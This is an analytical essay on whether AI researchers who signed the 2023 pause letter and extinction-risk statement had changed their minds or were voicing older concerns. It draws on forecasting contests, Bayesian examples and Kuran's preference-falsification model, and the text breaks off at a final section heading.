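# Did AI researchers change their minds in 2023, or say what they already thought?

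## The 2023 statements and two explanations for them

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed public warnings about advanced AI. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months (the March letter). At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a single sentence that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (the May statement). Both came soon after OpenAI released two products: ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, and GPT-4, a stronger model of the same kind.

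The timing has two obvious explanations. The new systems may have changed what researchers believed about AI. Or many researchers may have worried for years and become willing to say so only in 2023.

### What the signatories put their names to

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asks for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also calls for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research, among other policies.

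The March letter lists propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and the loss of control over civilisation in one paragraph, and a person could have signed out of worry about any of them. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signer thought extinction was.

The footnotes give more direct evidence about timing. The Institute cited twelve works to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks, and eleven of them were from 2022 or earlier. It cited two reports on GPT-4 to support the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive", both from March 2023 and only a few days old.

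According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, other experts, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else learned of the letter when asked to sign. Someone shared the text on social media before the Institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the letter on 29 March, a week after the date it bears. The letter had 27,565 signatures in a copy the Institute made on 5 May, and it now has 31,810. Anyone could sign, so the total is a poor guide to opinion among AI researchers.

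The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is far shorter. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They propose no remedy and give no date or probability. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about the nature of the risk, or about what to do, could still sign. In a 2025 newsletter, the Center said the statement's purpose was to establish a consensus about the risks.

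The Center also wrote a preamble, which matters more here than the sentence beneath it. It said that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the worst risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was meant to remove that obstacle and "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared the worry. (A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble on the day of release, so it was not added later. The preamble is good evidence that the organisers already believed researchers were holding back, but weaker evidence of what the signatories had privately thought the year before.

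More than 350 people had signed the statement by 30 May. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This verification makes the list a better record of expert opinion than the March one.

### Who signed, and who did not

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. In 2023 each took a different public position on AI.

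Bengio signed both documents. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, from the research institute he founded, dates his March signature to the 29th. Hinton signed only the May statement. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed neither. "I disagree with its premise," he wrote of the March letter in a tweet he later deleted, which is quoted in IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. In April he and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, argued against the pause in an online discussion that VentureBeat covered. All three laureates could see the same public systems, so the evidence from ChatGPT and GPT-4 was not enough to lead them all to the same conclusion.

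Russell also signed both documents, as did Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). The heads of the leading companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed only the May statement. In March, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign the letter and had rejected a voluntary pause. The letter asked these companies to stop part of their work, whereas an executive could sign the May statement and carry on as before, so the May signatures don't show that the executives changed their minds in the ten weeks between the two.

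Some signatures need no explanation, because the people who signed had been warning in public for years. The March letter's footnotes cite Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and a 2017 book by Max Tegmark, the Institute's president. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to promote the May statement, told O'Brien that people used to mock him for his concern about extinction. The signatures that need explaining are those of people who had said little or nothing before 2023.

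### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts surveys AI researchers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the March letter (in the news by 29 March) |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton confirms that he has left Google |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the May statement |
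| 11 to 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts and colleagues survey researchers again |

At first sight, the timing suggests that researchers changed their minds. ChatGPT was released sixteen weeks before the date on the March letter (HISTORY.com editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). GPT-4 was released only eight days before the letter, and Guzman (2023) reported the release the day it happened, in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. GPT-4 also gave researchers new evidence to consider. By OpenAI's own account, it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

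But ChatGPT also gave researchers who had long worried about AI a public that wanted to hear from them. Murray (2023) noted that more than 100 million people were using it by January 2023. Because the launch gave researchers both a reason to change their minds and an occasion to say what they already thought, the timing of their statements alone cannot show which they did.

Researchers also didn't all see the evidence at the same time. ChatGPT was built on a model that finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022), and the company spent six months refining GPT-4 before releasing it. Its senior staff, several of whom signed the May 2023 statement, must have known by the autumn of 2022 roughly what GPT-4 could do. If the new models changed their minds, this probably happened before most of the field had seen either ChatGPT or GPT-4.

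The two explanations are hard to separate in Hinton's case. CNN reported that he left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, but he has also described a recent change in his expectations.

The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) gathered 738 responses, and 48% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues put most of the same questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. These researchers expected machines to match human workers considerably sooner than the 2022 respondents had. Both products, both statements and a great deal of press coverage appeared between the two surveys, so any of them could have contributed to a difference in the answers.

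### Two claims about the same people

A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Updating* means changing a credence in response to evidence. A *private belief* is the credence a person actually holds, and an *expressed belief* is what they say or sign publicly under their own name. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for expressing, under social pressure, a view that differs from one's private view. Keeping quiet is milder, because a researcher who never mentions a worry has not misstated it, though colleagues may still wrongly conclude that the researcher isn't worried.

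The *updating explanation* is that signatories spoke in 2023 because their beliefs had recently changed. If so, they would have expressed much less concern in early 2022, even in confidence, than they did a year later.

The *release explanation* is that the same people already had this concern and spoke in 2023 because speaking had become easier. If someone had asked them in confidence in early 2022, they would have given roughly the answer they gave in May 2023.

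Clara is an invented researcher who works on machine translation at a university. She signs a warning only if she thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify the trouble that signing might bring her. She says nothing in the summer of 2022, then signs a warning in May 2023.

In one history that fits, her credence in 2022 was 0.01, and she would have needed 0.05 to speak. She then spent a month with GPT-4, her credence rose to 0.10, and she signed. In another, her credence was 0.10 all along. In 2022 she would have needed 0.30 to risk her department's ridicule, but once Bengio and Hinton had spoken publicly, 0.05 was enough. In both histories, an outsider sees her stay silent and then sign. The histories differ in her credence in the summer of 2022, which nobody wrote down.

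Clara's credence could also have changed for more than one reason. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is roughly the chance that someone builds sufficiently advanced AI by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do (the *conditional risk*). Suppose Clara always puts the conditional risk at 0.1. If GPT-4 raises her credence in advanced AI by 2050 from 0.2 to 0.6, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe triples, from 0.02 to 0.06. She has updated, and her concern is more urgent, but she thinks advanced AI is just as dangerous as she did before. Evidence about *timelines* (when people expect AI to reach a given level) is therefore separate from evidence about conditional risk.

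The organisers of the two statements made comments that support both explanations. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the letter had given voice to a "huge undercurrent of concern", which suggests that researchers were saying what they already thought. The same FAQs gave the institute's working assumption that AI able to compete with the best humans at almost any task was possible "sooner than many expected", which suggests that researchers had changed their minds. Hendrycks more definitely supported the first explanation, telling Roose that the May statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He had approached such people for signatures, so he was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in presenting the concern as widespread.

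Both explanations assume the signatories were sincere, which some critics doubted. Goudarzi (2023) quotes a tweet in which the linguist Emily Bender described the May statement as a way to distract people from what AI companies were already doing, such as taking data and amplifying bias. An executive with a product to sell could conceivably have that motive, but it is a strained explanation for why Barto, a retired professor, or the climate and pandemic researchers signed.

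### What depends on the answer

People outside the field cannot easily judge the danger of AI and have to rely partly on experts. What the signatures mean to them depends on which explanation is right.

If the researchers changed their minds in 2023, their signatures are new evidence, because people who understood the technology became more worried after looking at the latest systems. The 350 signatures would still not be 350 independent findings, since most of the signatories were reacting to the same few models. If they were voicing an older concern, the signatures are little evidence about GPT-4, but they show that concern among experts was more common and had lasted longer than outsiders knew. That concern would rest mostly on the older arguments, which a critic could not refute by showing that GPT-4 was overrated.

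Researchers' earlier silence is evidence of low concern only to the extent that concerned researchers would have spoken. Suppose an outsider in 2021 thought there was a 30% chance that a given researcher was seriously worried, then noticed that the researcher had never said so. Suppose too that researchers who weren't worried never claimed to be. If only one in ten worried researchers kept quiet, the outsider should have lowered the estimate to about 4%. If nine in ten did, the outsider should have lowered it only to about 28%.

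## The case that researchers changed their minds

The argument that researchers changed their minds in 2023 has four steps:

1. GPT-4 and the models just before it did things that many experts had not expected for years.
2. Models are likelier to do such things if human-level AI is near than if it is far off.
3. An expert who reasons well should therefore have become more confident that human-level AI is near, and more worried about it.
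4. That change of belief is why the expert signed.

An expert could disagree with the argument at any step. Some may have expected GPT-4. Others may have found it astonishing but still thought it was a dead end. Still others may have believed human-level AI was close and looked forward to it.

### What forecasters had expected

Predictions written down beforehand are better evidence than later recollections, because people easily exaggerate their surprise or foresight once they know the outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who later signed the May statement, collected some of these predictions. In August 2021 his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each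 of the next three years.

The two tests that matter most here are MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, with no answer options to choose from. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
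| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU were also both above the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect one above 50% until 2025, but it came three years earlier. In the conference talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) called the progress "much faster than predicted".

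Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026. The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per person for each prediction. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter, while Samotsvety's had no such limit.

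Steinhardt concluded that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. That is plausible, but he had no comparable set of predictions from researchers, so his evidence about them is weaker and consists mostly of impressions. When he first saw the forecast of more than 50% by 2025, he thought it wildly optimistic, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless test because it was so far beyond what AI could do. In the 2021 paper that introduced MATH, Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks and others reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued.

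The surprise is hard to credit to ChatGPT or GPT-4, because the score of 50.3% belonged to Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. In July, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and he graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). A version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics scored 69.6% on MATH, slightly below the middle of his range. GPT-4 also set the record on MMLU, where OpenAI reported a score of 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. That was somewhat above the middle of his range. So GPT-4 did not much surprise Steinhardt, whose contest is the best record of how surprising the previous year had been. OpenAI published the MATH score only on 31 May 2023, the day after the May statement, which was too late to influence signatories outside the company.

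In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one forecaster said they stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

Steinhardt also looked at a separate 2022 tournament in which AI experts and generalist forecasters predicted scores for 2024. The experts' predictions seemed to be holding up better, the opposite of his impression a year before. He suggested that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas participants in the tournament had to give exact numbers and were paid a little for accuracy. The experts who took part may also have been better informed than most.

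Very few of the people who signed in 2023 can have made forecasts of this kind. Their expectations were probably more informal, the kind people mention to colleagues, and there is fairly good evidence that they were surprised. The evidence is much weaker for the minority who followed the benchmarks closely.

### Gates, Microsoft's researchers and Hofstadter

According to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance* (2023), the Microsoft co-founder challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without being trained for its questions. The exam is a university-level test for American high-school students, and Gates expected the work to take two or three years. In *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), he wrote that he set the challenge in mid-2022 and that OpenAI demonstrated the model that September. It got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice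 questions right. Gates ranked the demonstration alongside seeing a graphical user interface for the first time in 1980.

Gates reported his expectation only after he knew the result, so it is weaker evidence than the contest forecasts. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the demonstration impressed him. But in the same essay, published on 21 March 2023, he wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought us substantially closer to "strong" AI, which could do everything a human brain can. He also wrote that the possibility of losing control of AI was "no more urgent today than it was before".

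Ten weeks later Gates signed the May statement. He had also said in 2015, in answers to questions on Reddit, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) concerned him. The argument fits Gates only if he changed his mind about the danger between late March and the end of May. It is simpler to suppose that he signed because of a concern he had held since at least 2015. His most forceful warnings came later. Tech Brew reported in August 2026 that he was giving a round of interviews about job loss and bioterrorism.

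A Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck tested GPT-4 before its release on tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which the March letter cites, describes the results. The team judged that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.

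The paper is limited evidence that experts changed their minds. Its authors did not record beforehand what they expected GPT-4 to do, and their employer, Microsoft, had invested heavily in OpenAI. One of them, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, appears on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. But he had organised a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, so he had been thinking about such questions for well over a decade.

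Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), provides better evidence of surprise because he had publicly argued the other side. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), a post that collects his remarks, describes how he energetically criticized GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI models. In Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. The accelerating progress, he said, "completely caught me off guard". Part of him now thought AI would eclipse people in five years, and part of him thought twenty.

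But Hofstadter's change of mind took much longer than a few months. He told Kim that his doubts began some twenty years earlier and grew with the chess computer Deep Blue, then programs that played Go, then translation systems. According to the post on his change of mind, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. His former student Melanie Mitchell wrote in a 2019 book that he told a room of Google engineers in May 2014 that AI terrified him.

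In 2014 he mainly feared that simple programs might reproduce what he most valued in human minds, and he strongly doubted that machines would soon overtake people. By 2023 he had lost that doubt, which makes him a clear case of someone who kept an old fear but changed his timeline. He spoke to Kim a month after the May statement, so the interview is better evidence that GPT-4 could shake an expert than of why anyone signed.

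### How far GPT-4 should have moved an expert

How much GPT-4's performance should change researchers' beliefs about human-level AI depends on how much more likely that performance was if human-level AI is near than if it is not. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Surprise at the performance does not justify a change of belief by itself.

Omar is an invented researcher. Early in 2022 he gives a probability of 15% to the claim that current methods will soon be enough to reach human-level AI. If that claim is true, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the next big model will perform as well as GPT-4 in fact did. If it is false, he thinks the chance is 10%. Then GPT-4 comes out, and his new credence is

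(0.15 × 0.60) ÷ (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10) = 0.09 ÷ 0.175 ≈ 0.51.

One model has raised his probability from 15% to about 51%. If he thinks such AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, his overall probability of that catastrophe rises from 1.5% to about 5.1%. That is just enough for Clara, the invented translation researcher, to have spoken in May 2023.

Omar's colleague Priya also starts at 15%, but she has followed the benchmarks and expects a model like GPT-4 whether or not current methods will soon produce human-level AI. She puts the chance of its performance at 90% if they will and 80% if they won't. Although she and Omar have seen the same model and reasoned equally well, her credence rises only to about 17%.

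So the argument applies only to signatories who were more like Omar than like Priya. Someone like Priya who signed in May 2023 would have had some other reason for becoming more worried, or for starting to say so.

### Carlsmith's objection

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought many people were reacting to GPT-4 as Omar did, though they had the information to react like Priya. His *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) describes a pattern he had seen in others and in himself. A company releases a better model, people try it, and some who had not worried about AI become much more worried. But anyone could have predicted that AI would improve, and if people know now what they will learn later, they should take it into account now.

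His objection rests on the principle that the credence a person holds today has to equal the average of all their possible future credences, each weighted by its probability. Predictable evidence can still change a person's credence, even in a predictable direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become surer, but that gain is balanced by a small chance of a very large fall.

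Omar passes this test. Before the release, he gave a 17.5% chance to performance like GPT-4's, which would raise his estimate to 51%, and an 82.5% chance to a worse result, which would lower it to about 7%. The weighted average of those two estimates is 15%, the same as his estimate before the release.

The same rule limits how much someone's alarm can later grow. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their credence in something will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If Omar had thought GPT-4's performance had a 50% chance of happening, seeing it could have raised his credence from 15% to at most 30%, not to 51%.

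Carlsmith realised that he had broken the rule. In a report that the March letter cites, he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that someone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together, the figures implied that if he were faced with such AI, he would be about 92% confident that it would not cause a catastrophe. Soon after releasing the report, he realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and that his 5% was too low.

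The usual reply is that most experts had not foreseen GPT-4. Carlsmith grants this in his opening paragraphs, where he says that people who did not expect AI to improve so much so soon had good reason to become more worried. The forecasts on MATH and MMLU suggest there were many such people. Carlsmith also allows for other unexpected evidence, such as experts signing letters and leaving their jobs. A researcher who signed in May might have learned more from the March letter, or from Hinton's departure from Google, than from GPT-4.

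He makes a further allowance for people who think that AI is probably coming but probably safe. Suppose travellers on a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. If they then pass the place where a sign would tell them there was no waterfall, and see no sign, they know there is one and their risk rises to 10%. They should have expected to become a little more worried, and so should a researcher who expected AI to keep improving. But a researcher whose estimate of the risk from AI goes from 1% to 20% on seeing exactly the model they expected must have made a mistake at some point.

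Carlsmith's objection is about how people should reason. Researchers who underrated GPT-4 in advance and then overreacted to it would still have changed their minds, and his essay is, if anything, evidence that this was happening. The objection does more to weaken what outsiders can infer from the signatures, because someone correcting an earlier mistake may have learned little new about AI.

His own reaction to the new models is harder to classify. He had expected language models to improve quickly, and he thinks the new ones did not change his considered beliefs much, and should not have. Even so, he reports that "some part of me was still surprised" when he tried one. A conclusion that had been abstract began to feel real to him. A signatory like him could truthfully say that GPT-4 had changed everything, even if he would have given much the same probability of catastrophe a year earlier.

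### Whether fluent language is evidence of general ability

Many sceptics about language models were impressed by GPT-4 but did not think it brought human-level AI much closer. They argue that producing fluent text and passing exams may require much less general ability than people assume. A person who passes a biology exam can usually do other things too, such as notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Examiners rely on that connection, but it may not hold for a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it very like the exam. The best-known statement of this position is the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which described language models as stitching together sequences of words without reference to meaning. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless cited that paper in the March letter as evidence of risk.

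Suppose a sceptic also starts at 15% and finds GPT-4 even more surprising than Omar did. The sceptic had given its performance a 12% chance if current methods would soon produce human-level AI and a 10% chance if they wouldn't. Because those chances are so close, the sceptic's credence rises to only 17.5%. Omar's whole change of mind depends on his judgement that GPT-4's performance was six times as likely if human-level AI was near, and nobody could measure that ratio in 2023.

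Hofstadter had been drawn to both views. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences at random, and he was sure there was no meaning behind them. He told Kim that symbols acquire meaning when they track things in the world, coherently and over a long time, and that the new chatbots' words increasingly did. He also described a "proof" from ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. He could believe all this because he was judging the direction and speed of progress, whereas many sceptics were judging the systems of the time.

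The test scores support his side somewhat. A model cannot solve a competition problem just by sounding plausible, so the rise on MATH from 6.9% to about 70% in under two years is hard to explain by fluency. It also helps his side that one model did well in law, biology and programming. Later systems have far surpassed these results, so the sceptics' position looks weaker now than it did then. But the signatories had to judge in spring 2023, when well-informed people could reasonably have put Omar's ratio at 6 or at not much more than 1.

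### From a changed belief to a signature

Even a researcher who had followed Omar to 51% would have needed a reason to think that human-level AI was dangerous. Steinhardt's contest provided one. AI systems did worse than forecast on only one test, adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures whether a system can withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that abilities were improving faster than expected while a property that matters for safety was improving more slowly than expected. Adversarial CIFAR-10 is only one narrow test of image recognition, but the contest's results suggest how a researcher could have become more worried about how soon human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

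Steinhardt also has the best-dated record of a change of mind among the signatories in this group. He raised his expectations of progress in August 2021, when he saw the forecasts, and the results of June 2022 surprised him again. If other signatories were like him, they did change their minds, but they began to before ChatGPT existed. But he was already publicly calling for more work on AI safety in July 2022, so it is not surprising that he signed in May 2023.

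The argument would be most convincing when applied to a signatory who had shown no earlier concern and had expected GPT-4 to be much less capable. Hinton and Bengio are the obvious candidates, since both said their expectations had recently changed.

Gary Marcus, by contrast, was among the best-known critics of language models, so his reasons for signing the March letter cannot have included a new respect for them. The Decoder listed him among the signatories. Someone who thinks these systems are unreliable may want a pause because companies were releasing them to millions of people.

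## The case that researchers voiced a concern they already held

An opinion can look rare for years and then look common within weeks, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind. Timur Kuran, the economist who coined the term "preference falsification", modeled how this happens, and the release explanation is easiest to understand as an application of his model.

Kuran was writing about revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, adds that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted it would succeed. Kuran's explanation is that a great many Iranians had hidden their opposition from the government, and so from each other. The release explanation holds that AI researchers similarly hid their worries about AI, though with far less at stake.

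### People who wait for others to speak

In Kuran's model, a person deciding what to say in public cares about reputation and honesty. Each side rewards its supporters, for instance with friendship or a sense of importance, and a bigger side can offer more. Hiding an opinion causes psychological discomfort, which grows with the gap between what people say and what they think. Kuran leaves out any hope of changing the outcome, because one person has so little influence.

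His model has two sides, a government and an opposition. If keeping quiet about AI takes the place of supporting the government, a researcher will speak when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

S is the share of colleagues the researcher expects to speak, and x, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the researcher privately agrees with the warning. F and f are the reputational rewards for speaking and for keeping quiet, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. All three functions are increasing, so speaking becomes more attractive when the researcher expects more colleagues to speak or is more worried. A researcher's *threshold* is the value of S at which they switch from silence to speech, and it is lower for people who are more worried.

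Kuran's best-known example comes from *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. In the example, each of ten people has a threshold, which is the percentage of the group that must already be speaking before that person will join in.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
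| Threshold after one change (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first only person 1 speaks. That makes 10%, and everyone else needs at least 20%, so no one joins. Then person 2's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, so person 2 speaks. Now 20% are speaking, which is enough for person 3. That makes 30%, which is enough for person 4, and so on up to person 9. Only person 10 stays quiet. Public dissent has gone from 10% to 90%, though only person 2's threshold changed.

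A small change in one person's threshold can change the result. If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, person 2 would have spoken and nobody would have followed. Someone who heard only people's public statements could not have told the two groups apart beforehand.

Kuran supposes that an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry made person 2 like the regime less, which lowered person 2's threshold. Eight people start speaking, but only person 2 feels differently about the regime than before. If 2023 was like this, only a few of the hundreds of researchers who signed had changed their minds.

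*Sparks and prairie fires* goes further, with a model in which growing discontent cannot start a revolution by itself, but people's expectations of each other can. In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population privately wants change as much as anyone can, and still nobody speaks, because nobody expects others to. In another, everyone ends up speaking if people come to believe that more than 20% will, and everyone stays quiet if they expect fewer. But these cases assume that nobody is willing to speak first, which was not true in AI, where Stuart Russell and others had been giving warnings for years.

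Kuran also assumes that everyone can see how many others have spoken. Brichoux and Johnson (2002), in *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action*, dropped that assumption and simulated protesters who could see only the people near them on a grid. Many runs produced only scattered protests. Adding a few activists who protested regardless of what others did could produce large and lasting protests, but only under some conditions, including that each person could observe a fairly large group. Before 2023, most AI researchers probably knew the opinions of people in their own laboratory and people they met at conferences. A published list of signatories let the whole field see the same names at once.

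### What could have lowered the thresholds

ChatGPT made it respectable, or at least normal, for researchers to talk about the dangers of AI. In 2015, Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and researchers who raised the subject then could expect similar jokes. By early 2023, the public was interested in the dangers and was asking researchers about them.

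ChatGPT may also have made speaking up seem more useful. In Brichoux and Johnson's simulation, unlike in Kuran's model, ordinary people protest because they want to help the movement succeed, and they are most likely to join when they think one more person will make the most difference. A worried researcher in 2021 might not have feared ridicule but still seen no reason to think any government would listen. This version of the release explanation fits senior professors rather well, because those with permanent jobs and big reputations have little to lose from a colleague's joke. Fear alone doesn't explain well why they would stay silent for years about a possible catastrophe.

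The March letter then let researchers see what happened to people who signed such letters, including Russell and Bengio. People at the leading AI companies learned much less from it, since few of them, according to Roose, signed it.

Conditions were different by the end of May. The Center for AI Safety first showed its statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. According to Roose, it then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed. That order makes sense for starting a cascade, because influential people count for more in Kuran's model. An army lieutenant in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote region, and few people in AI had more weight than Hinton.

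The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong", so an OpenAI engineer who signed two weeks later was publicly agreeing with the chief executive.

So the May signatures can easily be explained without supposing that anybody's beliefs had changed. But the same facts make the signatures weaker evidence of concern. Once their boss and the most famous people in the field have signed, some employees may find it awkward not to, and may sign a sentence they only half believe. In Kuran's model, a successful revolution similarly wins the support of people who privately preferred the old regime, which is one reason new rulers so often distrust their own supporters. Some late signers may also have been persuaded by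 the names already on the list. A researcher who thought "if Hinton is worried, perhaps I should be" had changed their mind, but an outsider couldn't tell that from the list.

### What people said about private worries

The most direct testimony that researchers already held these concerns comes from Hendrycks, who described the May statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders. He also told Roose that people wrongly believed, even within the AI community, that there were only "a handful of doomers", when "many people privately would express concerns about these things". If he was right, both conditions for a cascade were met, because many researchers were worried and underestimated how many of their colleagues were too.

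Hendrycks was well placed to know how widespread concern was, but he also wanted his statement to succeed, and saying that many researchers are worried encourages more of them to say so publicly. Kuran describes one of a revolutionary leader's main jobs as encouraging people to speak by telling them that almost everyone secretly agrees with them. The leader need only sense that hidden discontent is common, without knowing how common. Khomeini told his followers that the Shah's soldiers were on their side, while he privately doubted that the revolution would succeed. Hendrycks may well have been right, but he gave Roose no number, and he would have had a reason to say the same thing whether he had met thirty worried researchers or three hundred.

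The same goes for the Center's preamble about the difficulty of voicing such concerns. The Center was asking for signatures, and one way to get them is to tell possible signatories that others feel as they do.

In a 2023 interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bengio also described a taboo among AI researchers on discussing such risks. He had been a leading figure in the field for decades and knew its habits well. But he had just begun to warn the public himself, and a taboo is a fairly comfortable explanation for not having done so earlier. Still, his account is consistent with that of David Krueger, who remembered people mocking him for worrying about extinction. It also fits Ng's joke about Mars, which is useful evidence because Ng made it in 2015, when nobody had a reason to explain their silence.

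This is good evidence that researchers faced social disapproval for talking about extinction, but much weaker evidence that many of them had views they kept to themselves. A taboo keeps a subject out of conversation, seminars and papers, and a researcher who never hears it discussed may never form a view of it. When the taboo breaks, that researcher hears the arguments for the first time and may be persuaded by them, which would be a change of mind.

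Anything people said after May 2023 about their earlier views also calls for caution. Kuran notes that after a revolution it is prudent for people to exaggerate their part in it, and that many of them move back the date on which they lost faith in the old regime. Even after an election, when far less is at stake, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. By the summer of 2023, worry about AI had become a respectable opinion that Turing Award winners and chief executives shared, and a researcher who had felt slightly uneasy in 2021 could easily remember it as something more. Hidden concern is therefore hard to establish from testimony, and a cascade makes it harder by giving people a reason to say they were worried all along.

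### Signatories who had never been silent

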